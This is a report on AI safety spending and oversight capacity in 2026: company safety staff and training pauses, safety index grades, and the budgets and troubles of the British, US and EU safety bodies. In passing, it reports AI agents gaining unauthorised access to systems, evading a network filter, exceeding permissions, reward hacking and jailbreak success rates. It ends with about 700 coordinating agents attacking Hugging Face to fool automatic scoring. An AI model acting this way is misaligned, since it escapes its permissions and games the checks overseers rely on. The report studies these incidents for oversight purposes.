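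Meta has published a fairly detailed safety framework and rewards outsiders who find flaws linked to catastrophic risks. But the institute's reviewers criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former insider. Employees who fear legal action are less likely to object publicly when they think a release is dangerous. The institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI and no procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions. xAI did not return the institute's questionnaire, so it may have safety staff it didn't mention, though it could easily have reported them there.

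Anthropic's legal structure gives outsiders some power. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and generally elect a majority of its board. Anthropic's seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the Trust is much of a safeguard. He reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trustees, and as describing a Trust that resembles an ordinary governance body more than a safety body. Replacing directors is also a slow way to stop the release of a particular model.

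### Staff transfers, pauses and a shelved release

Anthropic made the largest transfer of staff that any developer disclosed in 2026. In early April it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers also moved temporarily from model training to safeguards and security, and the product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to normal work, and most had done so by early summer.

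Anthropic described the transfer on 31 August, in a post about incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The transfer had begun more than three months before the company disclosed those incidents. Anthropic's security staff had concluded that Mythos, its most capable model, was an attractive target for well-resourced attackers, and that the company's older controls were no longer adequate for its own use of AI agents. The engineers reduced the number of accounts with access to the models and blocked outgoing traffic from the company's computing clusters by default.

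One hundred and fifty people is nearly four times McAleese's 2025 count of Anthropic's technical safety staff. At his old figure of $600,000 per person a year, three months of their time would cost $22.5 million. A narrow count of safety funding would clearly include the work on preventing the theft of a dangerous model, but not most of the work on making the service more reliable for customers. The post gives no breakdown.

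Anthropic also slowed or repeated some of its training. In February it discarded three days of work on a model that had learned to game its rewards, and in April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month. After the July incidents it paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks and suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. The Indian Express, citing the prospectus, reports that the company delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns.

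OpenAI's interruptions followed more directly from its own failures. On 18 August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, the company announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its newest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. A month later, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models after an agent evaded a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. On 28 September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was permitted to do.

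The company soon released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz was calling the latest frontier model by early December. In *AI #197*, he judged it more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways. The start-up Gray Swan found that it cheated in only 0.8% of reward-hacking tests, the lowest rate of any model in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Together, these assessments could mean that the company gave up some usefulness for better behaviour, but they don't show that the pause or the cancelled release caused the improvement.

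### Does forgone development count as spending?

A pause has an opportunity cost, because chips stand idle or do less valuable work and a delayed model earns nothing. Leaving this cost out of safety spending would be unfair to a company that prevents harm by holding back a dangerous model, since a rival that released such a model and hired ten people to monitor it would appear to spend more on safety.

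Nobody can observe the cost of delaying a model. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $90 million a day. If a two-week delay to a new model reduced revenue by 5% for those two weeks, the loss would be about $63 million, nearly twice McAleese's estimate for four companies over a whole year. But the 5% is an invented number. The true figure might be close to zero if customers kept using the existing model and bought the new one later, and a company that wanted to look responsible could choose a much higher figure.

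Companies also often have mixed motives for a pause. A model that exceeds its permissions endangers the public, but it could also damage a customer's systems and lead to lawsuits. Anthropic had good commercial reasons to fix training tasks that taught its models to cheat. It would be odd to count the full cost of such a repair as a sacrifice for safety when the company would have done much of it anyway.

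It therefore makes sense to record pauses separately from funding totals, in weeks of delay and amounts of unused computing power. But Anthropic paid the 150 transferred engineers for work it can describe, so their salaries for those months can count as safety spending to the extent that the work aimed to prevent severe harm. If the company redirected paused computing power to safety experiments, that could count too, but only once.

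### Weaker promises and the AI Safety Index

Developers weakened their promises to pause during the same period in which they paused. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it needs as its models become more capable, and dropped a commitment to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or eliminated such commitments.

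A company can choose to pause for a few weeks at a convenient time and resume when it likes. The older promises could have required it to stop for as long as the safeguards were inadequate, even while rivals continued. The 2026 pauses are therefore evidence that safety concerns can interrupt development, but only weak evidence that a company would accept a long pause that threatened its market position.

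The Axios report drew on the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute publishes twice a year. For the summer 2026 edition, the institute gathered public documents and questionnaire answers on nine companies and sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six domains. Seven AI and governance experts then graded each company in each domain from A to F, choosing their own weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. The table compares the results with those from the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), on a scale with a maximum of 4.3.

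| Company | Score, summer 2025 | Score, summer 2026 | Overall grade, 2026 | Grade for existential safety, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | F | F |
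| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | F | F |

The scores for the three leading companies barely changed in a year in which their models became far more capable. Scores were lowest for existential safety, which covers a company's plans for controlling very advanced AI and its research on how to do so. The reviewers called the companies' efforts in this area "entirely inadequate" and objected that methods for detecting a dangerous model do not prevent it from doing harm.

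None of the index's 37 indicators measures safety spending or staff numbers. Its evidence stops at 3 June 2026, after Anthropic began its staff transfer but before the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's pauses. The institute also campaigns on AI risk, and two of the indicators reflect this: whether a company answered the institute's questionnaire, and whether it endorsed the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. A company that tested its models thoroughly but disagreed with the institute's aims would lose some credit. One of the seven graders, Stuart Russell, supported the institute's 2023 pause letter.

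A company can also earn a good grade by documenting its procedures well. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores do not certify how safely individual models behave. Gray Swan's tests measure that more directly, and their results only partly agree with the index. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places for avoiding reward hacking, while xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of cases. Google DeepMind came third in the index, but its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of cases. However, two newer Google models ranked highest for resisting malicious instructions hidden in web pages and documents.

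### Competition as an explanation

Competition is the most common explanation for why companies that warn about AI don't devote more to safety. A chip running a safety experiment can't also train the next model or serve a customer. If one developer slows down, its rivals may win its customers and release equally dangerous systems anyway. On this view, company heads may be sincere about the danger but can do little about it alone.

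Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have each supported the option of a pause. But the Future of Life Institute notes that every such proposal depends on several companies in several countries stopping together, on terms that each could verify. Mowshowitz found the same condition in Anthropic's prospectus. By his reading, Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. Many Anthropic employees want the power to slow this kind of development.

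Anthropic replies that competition can also improve safety. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wanted to start "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful developer can succeed commercially. If customers prefer trustworthy models, competitors will have to invest in safety too. The company also says that it can pace its own work by putting safety ahead of speed, but that an industry-wide slowdown needs governments and rivals to cooperate. Its transfer of engineers and its training freezes are examples of the pacing it can do alone.

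Critics think competition is lowering developers' safety standards. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who helped found a group that sets safety standards, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". The evidence is mixed. Several developers published fuller safety frameworks in 2026, which looks like a race to the top, but they did so as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached, and most of them also weakened their commitments to pause.

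Competition explains shortages of computing power and time better than it explains small teams. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus. McAleese counted 40 technical safety staff at the company, who at his rates would cost $24 million a year, or about 0.02% of that sum. Anthropic has committed far more than its cash reserves to future computing, so not all of the money is free to spend, but it could hire ten times as many safety researchers without affecting its ability to compete. If it doesn't, the reason is more likely to be a shortage of suitable people or a judgement that more of them wouldn't help much.

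Competition also doesn't explain why companies in the same market behave so differently. xAI and Anthropic both sell advanced models and compete for many of the same customers and engineers. The institute's reviewers still gave xAI an F and Anthropic a C+, so the companies' leaders evidently had some freedom to choose.

Competition is an even weaker excuse for keeping safety resources secret. A developer could publish the percentage of its computing power that goes to safety, or the number of people on its safety teams, without giving much away. It might reasonably hide its total computing power, since a rival could use that figure to predict its next model. A more likely deterrent to disclosing safety resources is that employees can tell reporters when a company falls short of a number it has announced, as OpenAI found in 2024.

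## Government budgets and staff for AI safety

Governments disclose more about their spending on AI safety than companies do, because ministries publish plans and legislatures vote on the money. The sums are small by the industry's standards. The US Congress gave CAISI at most $10 million for fiscal 2026, while Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 averaged more than $10 million every three hours.

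### Britain

AISI began in 2023 as a government taskforce with £100 million in start-up money. It received £66 million for April 2025 to March 2026, which is not a cut, because the £100 million was not an annual budget. DSIT, the science department that runs AISI, called the £66 million "continued investment" (DSIT, 2025). This was a little under 0.5% of the department's £13.9 billion research budget and about a fifth of what the national weather service received.

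In October 2025, DSIT published plans that cut AISI's funding in real terms, giving it £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, or £240 million in all (DSIT, 2025). According to a footnote, this would "maintain current operations". Of the nine programmes in the department's table, only AISI and Britain's contributions to EU programmes were to get less in 2026/27 than in the year before. If prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy about as much as £55 million did in 2025/26. The department's total research budget was to grow faster than inflation.

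Level funding does not suit AISI well, because its workload depends on how many models developers release and how much those models can do, and neither has been stable. However, DSIT described its figures as a guide and kept the freedom to move money between years and towards programmes that were doing well.

The Budget of 28 October 2026 reversed the cut by giving AISI another £120 million, but HM Treasury did not announce how many years the money would cover. It did give periods for some smaller items, such as £23 million over three years for an institute that studies AI's economic effects. AISI's annual budget depends heavily on how long the £120 million has to last, as the table shows. The table assumes that this money comes on top of the planned £60 million.

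| Years covered by the £120 million | Extra money per year | AISI's total per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £120 million | £180 million |
| 2 | £60 million | £120 million |
| 3 | £40 million | £100 million |
| 4 | £30 million | £90 million |

The new £120 million seems most likely to be spread over three years, because the 2025 plan has three full financial years left after the current one. AISI's budget would then rise by two-thirds, to £100 million a year. If the institute spends all the new money by March 2030, it will have £360 million over the plan's four years instead of £240 million, however the Treasury divides it. But a Budget announcement is only a plan, and Parliament approves departments' spending each year.

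AISI's £120 million is 29% of the £415 million that techUK counts as AI security spending in the Budget. Most of the rest pays for defences against attacks or outbreaks rather than work on AI models. The £165 million biosecurity programme includes £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats, and £65 million for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures. A £70 million centre will use AI tools to look for weak points in the computer systems of critical infrastructure. Another £60 million will start a "National Cyber Shield", including a £25 million fund for British AI and cybersecurity companies. These projects could save many lives if someone used AI to design a pathogen or attack a power grid, but they would not help anyone find out whether a new model can evade its developer's controls.

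techUK represents technology companies, and it had asked the government to give AISI more money. Evidently at least part of the industry regards the institute as useful, though companies may find it easy to support a body that has no power to regulate them. techUK also pointed out a gap. The government has a roadmap for developing third-party assurance, in which outside organisations check AI systems, but the roadmap has no dedicated funding.

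### The United States

Several figures for CAISI's budget circulate, and some are much more authoritative than others. US fiscal years start on 1 October, so fiscal 2027 began in October 2026.

| Amount | Period | Where it comes from | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | Fiscal 2026 | Appropriation act | Enacted, then continued by a stopgap law until 11 December |
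| $28 million | Fiscal 2027 | The administration's budget request | Requested |
| $20 million a year | Fiscal 2027 to 2032 | H.R. 9363, a House bill | Approved by one committee in June |
| About $100 million a year | None given | The bill's sponsor | An opinion about what CAISI needs |

President Trump signed the fiscal 2026 act on 23 January 2026, according to *Final FY2026 NASA/NOAA Appropriations Bill Clears Senate, White House is Next* (2026). The explanatory statement that accompanied the act, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, set aside "no less than $55,000,000" for AI work at NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, and "up to $10,000,000" of that for CAISI. NIST could therefore have given CAISI less than $10 million, but FedScoop reported that the centre received the full amount, as it had in each of the two previous years. Congress also instructed NIST to evaluate American and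 Chinese AI capabilities as well as foreign models, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*.

For fiscal 2027, the administration asked to increase CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two NIST officials. The presentation does not explain why the starting figure is $11 million when Congress had approved up to $10 million. NIST may have given CAISI an extra $1 million, since its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* puts the agency's total AI budget for fiscal 2026 at $56 million, which is $1 million above the minimum Congress set. Inflation does not explain the difference, because NIST adds its inflation adjustment separately.

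The submission also shows that CAISI would get all of the $17 million increase in NIST's AI budget, which would rise from $56 million to $73 million. Funding for the agency's other AI work would stay at $45 million, a slight cut after inflation.

CAISI's staff numbers are harder to determine because NIST's summary tables do not separate CAISI from the rest of its AI work. NIST's AI budget paid for 93 posts, or 82 full-time equivalents (FTEs), in fiscal 2026. If staff were spread in proportion to money, CAISI would have had about 16 of those FTEs, compared with more than 100 technical staff at AISI. The request would add 34 posts, but NIST expects them to provide only 25 FTEs in the first year, presumably because new staff would start partway through it.

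Under NIST's budget request, CAISI would grow while most of the agency shrank. NIST requested an increase only for its AI programme, and funding for its laboratories as a whole would fall by about 14%. The biotechnology programme would lose a third of its budget, which could weaken CAISI, since the centre is supposed to test models for biological dangers and its staff might want to consult NIST's biologists.

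Some of the $28 million would go towards CAISI's commercial role, which Gates and Szakal describe as securing America's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations, including FAR.AI and the software industry's trade association, wrote to House appropriators asking for more money for NIST and CAISI. They argued mainly that testing and standards help the United States stay ahead, and did not name a sum. This argument may be the most likely to persuade the current Congress, but it could also leave CAISI with many commercial tasks for the same few people who do its safety testing.

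H.R. 9363, Representative Jay Obernolte's bill, would establish CAISI in law, so that a later administration could not simply abolish it. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year for six years. That is twice what CAISI had but $8 million less than the administration requested for fiscal 2027.

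Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" for the number of duties it gives CAISI. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher figure, and the senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported $100 million. The amendment might well have passed with that much agreement, but Obernolte withdrew it because, he said, nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed. His $100 million is therefore a rough judgement rather than a sum of the costs of each task.

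The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its draft of the fiscal 2027 funding bill on 12 November. The committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and mentions AI as one of several research fields, but gives no separate figure for CAISI. That omission is weak evidence about the committee's intentions, because Congress put CAISI's fiscal 2026 amount in an explanatory statement. The House version would give NIST's laboratories $725 million, slightly less than the administration requested. If that total is enacted, any large increase for CAISI will have to come from funding for NIST's other research.

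Congress had not passed any of its regular funding bills when fiscal 2027 began, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). A stopgap law freezes spending at the previous year's levels until 11 December. Education Week's *Senate GOP Proposes Steady Education Funding, Setting Up Budget Showdown* (2026) reported that some Republicans hoped to finish the bills by then, while Senator Patty Murray wanted another stopgap to last until Democrats take control of Congress in January. At the start of December, CAISI was therefore still funded at its fiscal 2026 level, and none of the larger sums had become law.

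### Pay and recruitment

Ordinary salaries in the US civil service were capped at $195,200 in 2025. McAleese put a typical Anthropic salary in 2023 at $360,000, and employees of frontier developers may also own shares worth far more than their pay. An engineer who leaves such a company for CAISI could easily lose half of their income.

Extra money will help the centre hire specialists only if it may spend the money on higher salaries or more posts. H.R. 9363 caps the number of "critical technical experts" that CAISI could hire. Obernolte proposed removing the cap, then withdrew that amendment too, again because he did not know the right number. With $100 million and a low cap, CAISI could buy computing power and pay contractors, but it might have too few specialists to design the tests and judge the results.

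NIST's request includes $16 million of new programme money for 34 posts, or about $470,000 per post to cover pay, computing and other costs. If other budgets were spent at roughly that rate, $10 million would support about 21 posts and $100 million about 210.

Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that CAISI should recruit talented people for "tours of duty", limited periods in government before they return to industry. A temporary pay cut is easier to accept, and recruits would bring recent knowledge of how developers build their models. But CAISI would keep losing experienced staff, and a tester who expects to work for OpenAI or Google next year has a reason not to upset either company. Banning testers from joining companies whose models they have tested would reduce this conflict of interest, but it would also make the posts much less attractive.

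Unstable funding also makes it harder to staff CAISI. Federal agencies without a budget shut down for 43 days in autumn 2025, and CAISI's funding is certain only until 11 December, so it can hardly promise anyone a secure job. Its abrupt changes of leadership have probably made staffing harder too.

AISI's growth shows that governments can recruit technical staff despite low public pay. It hired more than 100 while competing with Google DeepMind and other companies for people in London. It has had a budget several times CAISI's and, since 2025, a four-year spending plan. DSIT says that by March 2026 AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and signed access agreements with the main frontier developers. People who care about AI safety may accept a lower salary to work on it, but their number is probably limited, and AISI, CAISI and the EU AI Office all want to hire them.

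### The European Union

The AI Office's spending is harder to compare because the office is part of a European Commission department and has no separate budget like AISI's. The Commission pays the office's staff from its general staff budget and funds projects from wider digital programmes. One identifiable sum is a €9.08 million tender that the Commission opened in 2025 for outside help in assessing dangers from general-purpose models, such as loss of control and their use in developing biological weapons.

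Staff numbers are a better guide. The European office's unit for the most advanced models had about 36 of the office's roughly 145 employees in August 2026, while AISI had almost three times as many technical staff. The unit's staff also have to cover legal work that AISI does not have, because companies can contest the unit's fines in court, so it needs lawyers as well as engineers.

The unit can reduce its workload by relying on the risk assessments developers have to write under the AI Act, but someone still has to spot the poor ones. Other parts of the AI Office and the member states' regulators can help with some of this, although they have their own duties under the Act. Even half of the 150 people Dagens PS thought the unit needed would be twice its current staff.

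### Other governments

Few other countries publish a separate figure for AI safety funding. The table lists the official amounts for three that do, alongside funding to develop AI or expand its use. The governments committed all these amounts between 2022 and 2024, so they do not show what the institutes spend now.

| Country | Official commitment to AI safety | Official commitment to developing AI |
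|---|---|---|
| Canada | C$50 million over five years for the Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$2 billion, mainly for computing power |
| Singapore | S$50 million for the Digital Trust Centre, which later became the national AI safety institute | More than S$1 billion over five years |
| India | ₹205 million for the "Safe and Trusted AI" part of the IndiaAI Mission, over five years | ₹103.7 billion for the whole mission |

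Canada's C$10 million a year is less than the US CAISI has, but Canada's economy is less than a tenth the size of America's. Singapore's funding predates its safety institute and also paid for research on privacy and other kinds of digital trust. India's AI mission allocates about 0.2% of its money to safety, and that share also covers work on bias and privacy.

South Korea opened an AI safety institute in November 2024 with plans for about 30 staff. Japan's institute is part of a government agency for information technology and involves several ministries, so its costs are hard to isolate. China's AI Safety and Development Association is a network of existing universities and research organisations, more of a forum than an agency with its own laboratory. Even a published budget for it would be a poor measure of what China spends on AI safety.

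### How far behind AISI is CAISI?

The Associated Press has put CAISI's budget at an eighth of that of its British counterpart, AISI, and Transformer has put it at about a sixth. An eighth is the better figure for 2026. At about $1.33 to the pound, AISI's £60 million is $80 million, eight times CAISI's $10 million. The ratio is the same using AISI's earlier budget of £66 million ($88 million) and NIST's figure of $11 million for CAISI. Transformer may have divided 60 by 10 without converting pounds into dollars, or it may have counted money for CAISI from other sources.

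The ratio of AISI's budget to CAISI's could soon change a lot. With £100 million a year, AISI would have about 13 times as much as CAISI if CAISI stays at $10 million, or a little under five times as much if Congress grants the $28 million.

These ratios exaggerate the difference between the two countries' spending on AI testing and standards. NIST spends another $45 million a year on AI outside CAISI, including research on how to measure what AI systems can do and how they fail. AISI's planned budget is only about 1.4 times NIST's whole AI budget. Much of the research outside CAISI concerns ordinary reliability, and a narrow count of safety funding would leave it out. But a consistent comparison that used a broad definition for Britain would also use it for the United States.

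### Money to promote AI

Most governments that pay for safety testing also spend money to develop, buy or spread AI. Britain's October 2026 Budget provided £415 million for AI security and just under £290 million for everything else in the AI package. If only AISI's £120 million counts as safety, promotion received more than twice as much.

A single Budget is a poor basis for comparing support for AI companies with safety funding, because large sums for the companies came earlier. In November 2025 the government set up a Sovereign AI Unit to support British AI firms, with up to £500 million. The 2026 Budget added £60 million to the unit's investment fund and, according to the Treasury, £60 million for buying new technology from British companies (techUK puts this at £80 million). The total of about £620 million is 1.7 times the £360 million that AISI would have over four years. Some of the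 purchases are meant to improve AI security, so the two sums overlap slightly. The comparison still understates Britain's support for AI relative to its safety funding, because it leaves out public supercomputers such as Isambard-AI in Bristol.

The gap is far wider in the United States. In July 2026 the federal government pledged $5 billion to increase the use of AI in government-backed science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). CAISI's $10 million is 0.2% of that. The pledge may cover several years, so the annual share could be higher, perhaps 1% if the money is spread over five. The defence department's plans are larger still. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the administration requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, more than 1,600 times the $28 million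 requested for CAISI.

In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI models. The Commission's €9 million safety tender is less than one two-thousandth of that amount. Counting staff salaries would add only €29 million a year, even for 145 officials at €200,000 each.

These ratios have the same weakness as the share test. Supercomputers cost far more than testers, so a low ratio does not show that a safety budget is too small. But a flat safety budget is harder to justify when the same government is paying to spread AI quickly into laboratories, hospitals and the armed forces.

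### Do security agencies already do the work?

A defender of these budgets could argue that funding for AISI and CAISI is a poor measure of government spending on AI safety. Intelligence services, armed forces and cybersecurity agencies also study AI threats, and counting their work could completely change the totals. Much of their spending is secret, so outsiders can't check. If the Pentagon used 1% of the requested $46 billion to test how AI systems fail or how enemies could misuse them, it would spend $460 million, or 46 times CAISI's appropriation.

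Some of this work is public in Britain. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the country's signals intelligence agency, is getting a new AI centre in Manchester to train government experts. The government also has a £210 million plan to protect its computer systems. Such spending reduces the harm that criminals or hostile states could do with AI. Some of it would also help against a rogue AI agent, because a well-defended hospital network is harder for any attacker to enter.

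Security agencies are less suited to the rest of AISI's and CAISI's work. A cybersecurity agency that finds and repairs weak software learns little about whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test. An intelligence service may discover a serious flaw in a model and keep it secret to protect its methods or exploit the flaw. Other developers then can't fix the same problem, and outside researchers can't check the result. Armed forces also want to use powerful AI, which may make them reluctant to recommend delaying it.

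The US administration asked Congress to give CAISI two and a half times as much money, partly to lead testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats. The administration knows what its security agencies do, including their secret work, so the request suggests that their work is not enough. Kratsios told Obernolte that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", although the administration he speaks for dislikes most AI regulation.

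## How overseers performed when tested in 2026

Between April and July 2026, CAISI lost two directors and had to stop publishing its findings. These troubles did not come from a budget cut, since Transformer reported that CAISI's appropriation was unchanged and that a loan from a federal technology fund brought its money for the year to about $15 million. Accounts of what overseers did during the year are therefore better evidence of their capacity than their budgets are.

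There are few such accounts, and they probably make overseers look worse than they are. Reporters hear about resignations and hacked companies, but seldom about flaws that testers find before a model's release and developers quietly fix.

### CAISI's directors and its unpublished reports

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI, but he lost the position within days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed him after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, with which the administration was feuding. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the Commerce Department's account, which is that it picked someone else while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. Neither account suggests that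 anyone doubted his ability. If the Post is right, the episode may put off other candidates, because most people who know frontier models well have worked for a company that makes them.

The replacement, Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, resigned on 20 July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, and the department expected to name a new director within weeks. In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that CAISI still had no permanent leader. Arvind Raman was its acting director while also running its parent agency, NIST, which he had joined three weeks before Fall left.

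CAISI's public work shrank over the same months. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would let government scientists test new models before release. A week later, Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the announcement had disappeared. White House officials had told CAISI to take it down while they finished an executive order on AI, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. After Trump signed the order in June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out the order, though it kept testing models internally. Members of Congress began asking about the missing reports in August, and in November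 the centre was still not publishing any.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from autumn 2025, shows the kind of information the public lost when the White House stopped CAISI's publications. It compares three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common method of getting round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. A business could use that figure when choosing a model. But the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the findings as proof that "American AI dominates", so CAISI's publications had a political use even before they were stopped.

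There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, because a detailed report on how well a model breaks into computer networks could help criminals choose their tools. Officials could withhold the technical details and still publish the conclusion. Without any reports, outsiders can't tell a model that did well in CAISI's tests from one that CAISI never examined.

Testing also gave CAISI little say in decisions. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's technology only days before the administration imposed export controls on the company's Mythos and Fable models, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the technology could do. Transformer concluded that those evaluations had little effect on the outcome, which came from a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI had the access and skill it needed in this case, so more money for testing might not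 have changed the outcome.

OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI's role and asked the government to give the centre more resources, which is good evidence that the company thought the centre's tests were competent. OpenAI also had a practical reason to prefer a civilian tester it had worked with since the Biden administration, because security officials might be quicker to delay a release.

### Would moving closer to the White House help?

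In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that the White House arrangement was informal.

Critics fear that White House staff will soften or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, also objected to the administration treating model safety as a national security matter. He thinks this favours secrecy and distracts from consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

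Others think that working near the president could bring CAISI prominence and perhaps money. The Mythos decision partly supports this view, since the advisers who argued over the export controls might have paid more attention to the results if they had worked with CAISI's testers every day. A White House official gave a similar reason for the move, blaming poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

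So far the drawbacks of the White House's greater involvement in CAISI are easier to find than the benefits. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISI about six months before October. If so, that involvement coincided with the halt to publication and Fall's departure. Congress had not approved any extra money by the start of December. Influence that depends on particular officials can also disappear quickly. In November the White House replaced Cairncross, reportedly because Trump thought he lacked the credentials for the job (Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*).

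The centre's new name matters much less, because it doesn't change what CAISI may test. Trump's order defines "Super Intelligence" as the technologies that federal law already calls artificial intelligence, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. CAISI's future place in government is a more serious uncertainty. The House bill to establish CAISI in law also calls for a study of moving it out of NIST, and some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Energy, State or War department. Trump's Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to recommend how the government should respond to AI, including how companies report breaches, and its advice could change CAISI's job again.

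### What AISI found, and what it can't compel

AISI had a steadier year. Outside evaluators use Inspect, AISI's free software for running tests. DSIT calls AISI the world's leading government body for AI safety research, but DSIT is AISI's parent department, so its assessment is not independent.

The documents that developers publish with their models are better evidence. Transformer found that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. Both companies also worked with CAISI, so this is about as fair a comparison as outsiders can get. But the companies choose what goes into these documents, and CAISI may have reported flaws to the government that the documents omit.

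When a developer lists a vulnerability that AISI found, the listing shows that AISI had real access and that the developer took the finding seriously enough to publish it. It doesn't show whether the developer fixed the flaw before release, or whether the fix worked against an attacker who tried a slightly different method. To judge AISI's effect, outsiders would need results from retesting each fix, or a record of releases that developers delayed on AISI's advice.

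AISI can't order a developer to fix a flaw or delay a release, and a developer could give it less time with the next model or end the access agreement. Company engineers may be more open about problems with a tester that can't fine them. But voluntary access is of little use when a developer has something serious to hide, which is when the public most needs an outside test.

AISI's connections make up for some of its lack of legal power. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and it works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre. In September 2025 the government appointed an interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. People worry about CAISI's temporary leadership and its closeness to the head of government, but AISI has both and still published a long report on trends in frontier AI.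 An evaluator close to political leaders can therefore still report its findings, but this probably depends on whether those leaders want them published, and neither AISI nor CAISI can insist on publication.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It meant to keep the AI agents apart, but some found a way to communicate and then attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to study what had happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

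OpenAI had reported that the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. But Wijk and his colleagues investigated and concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could fool it. This matters for preventing a repeat, because locking away the answers would not have removed the incentive to attack the scoring system.

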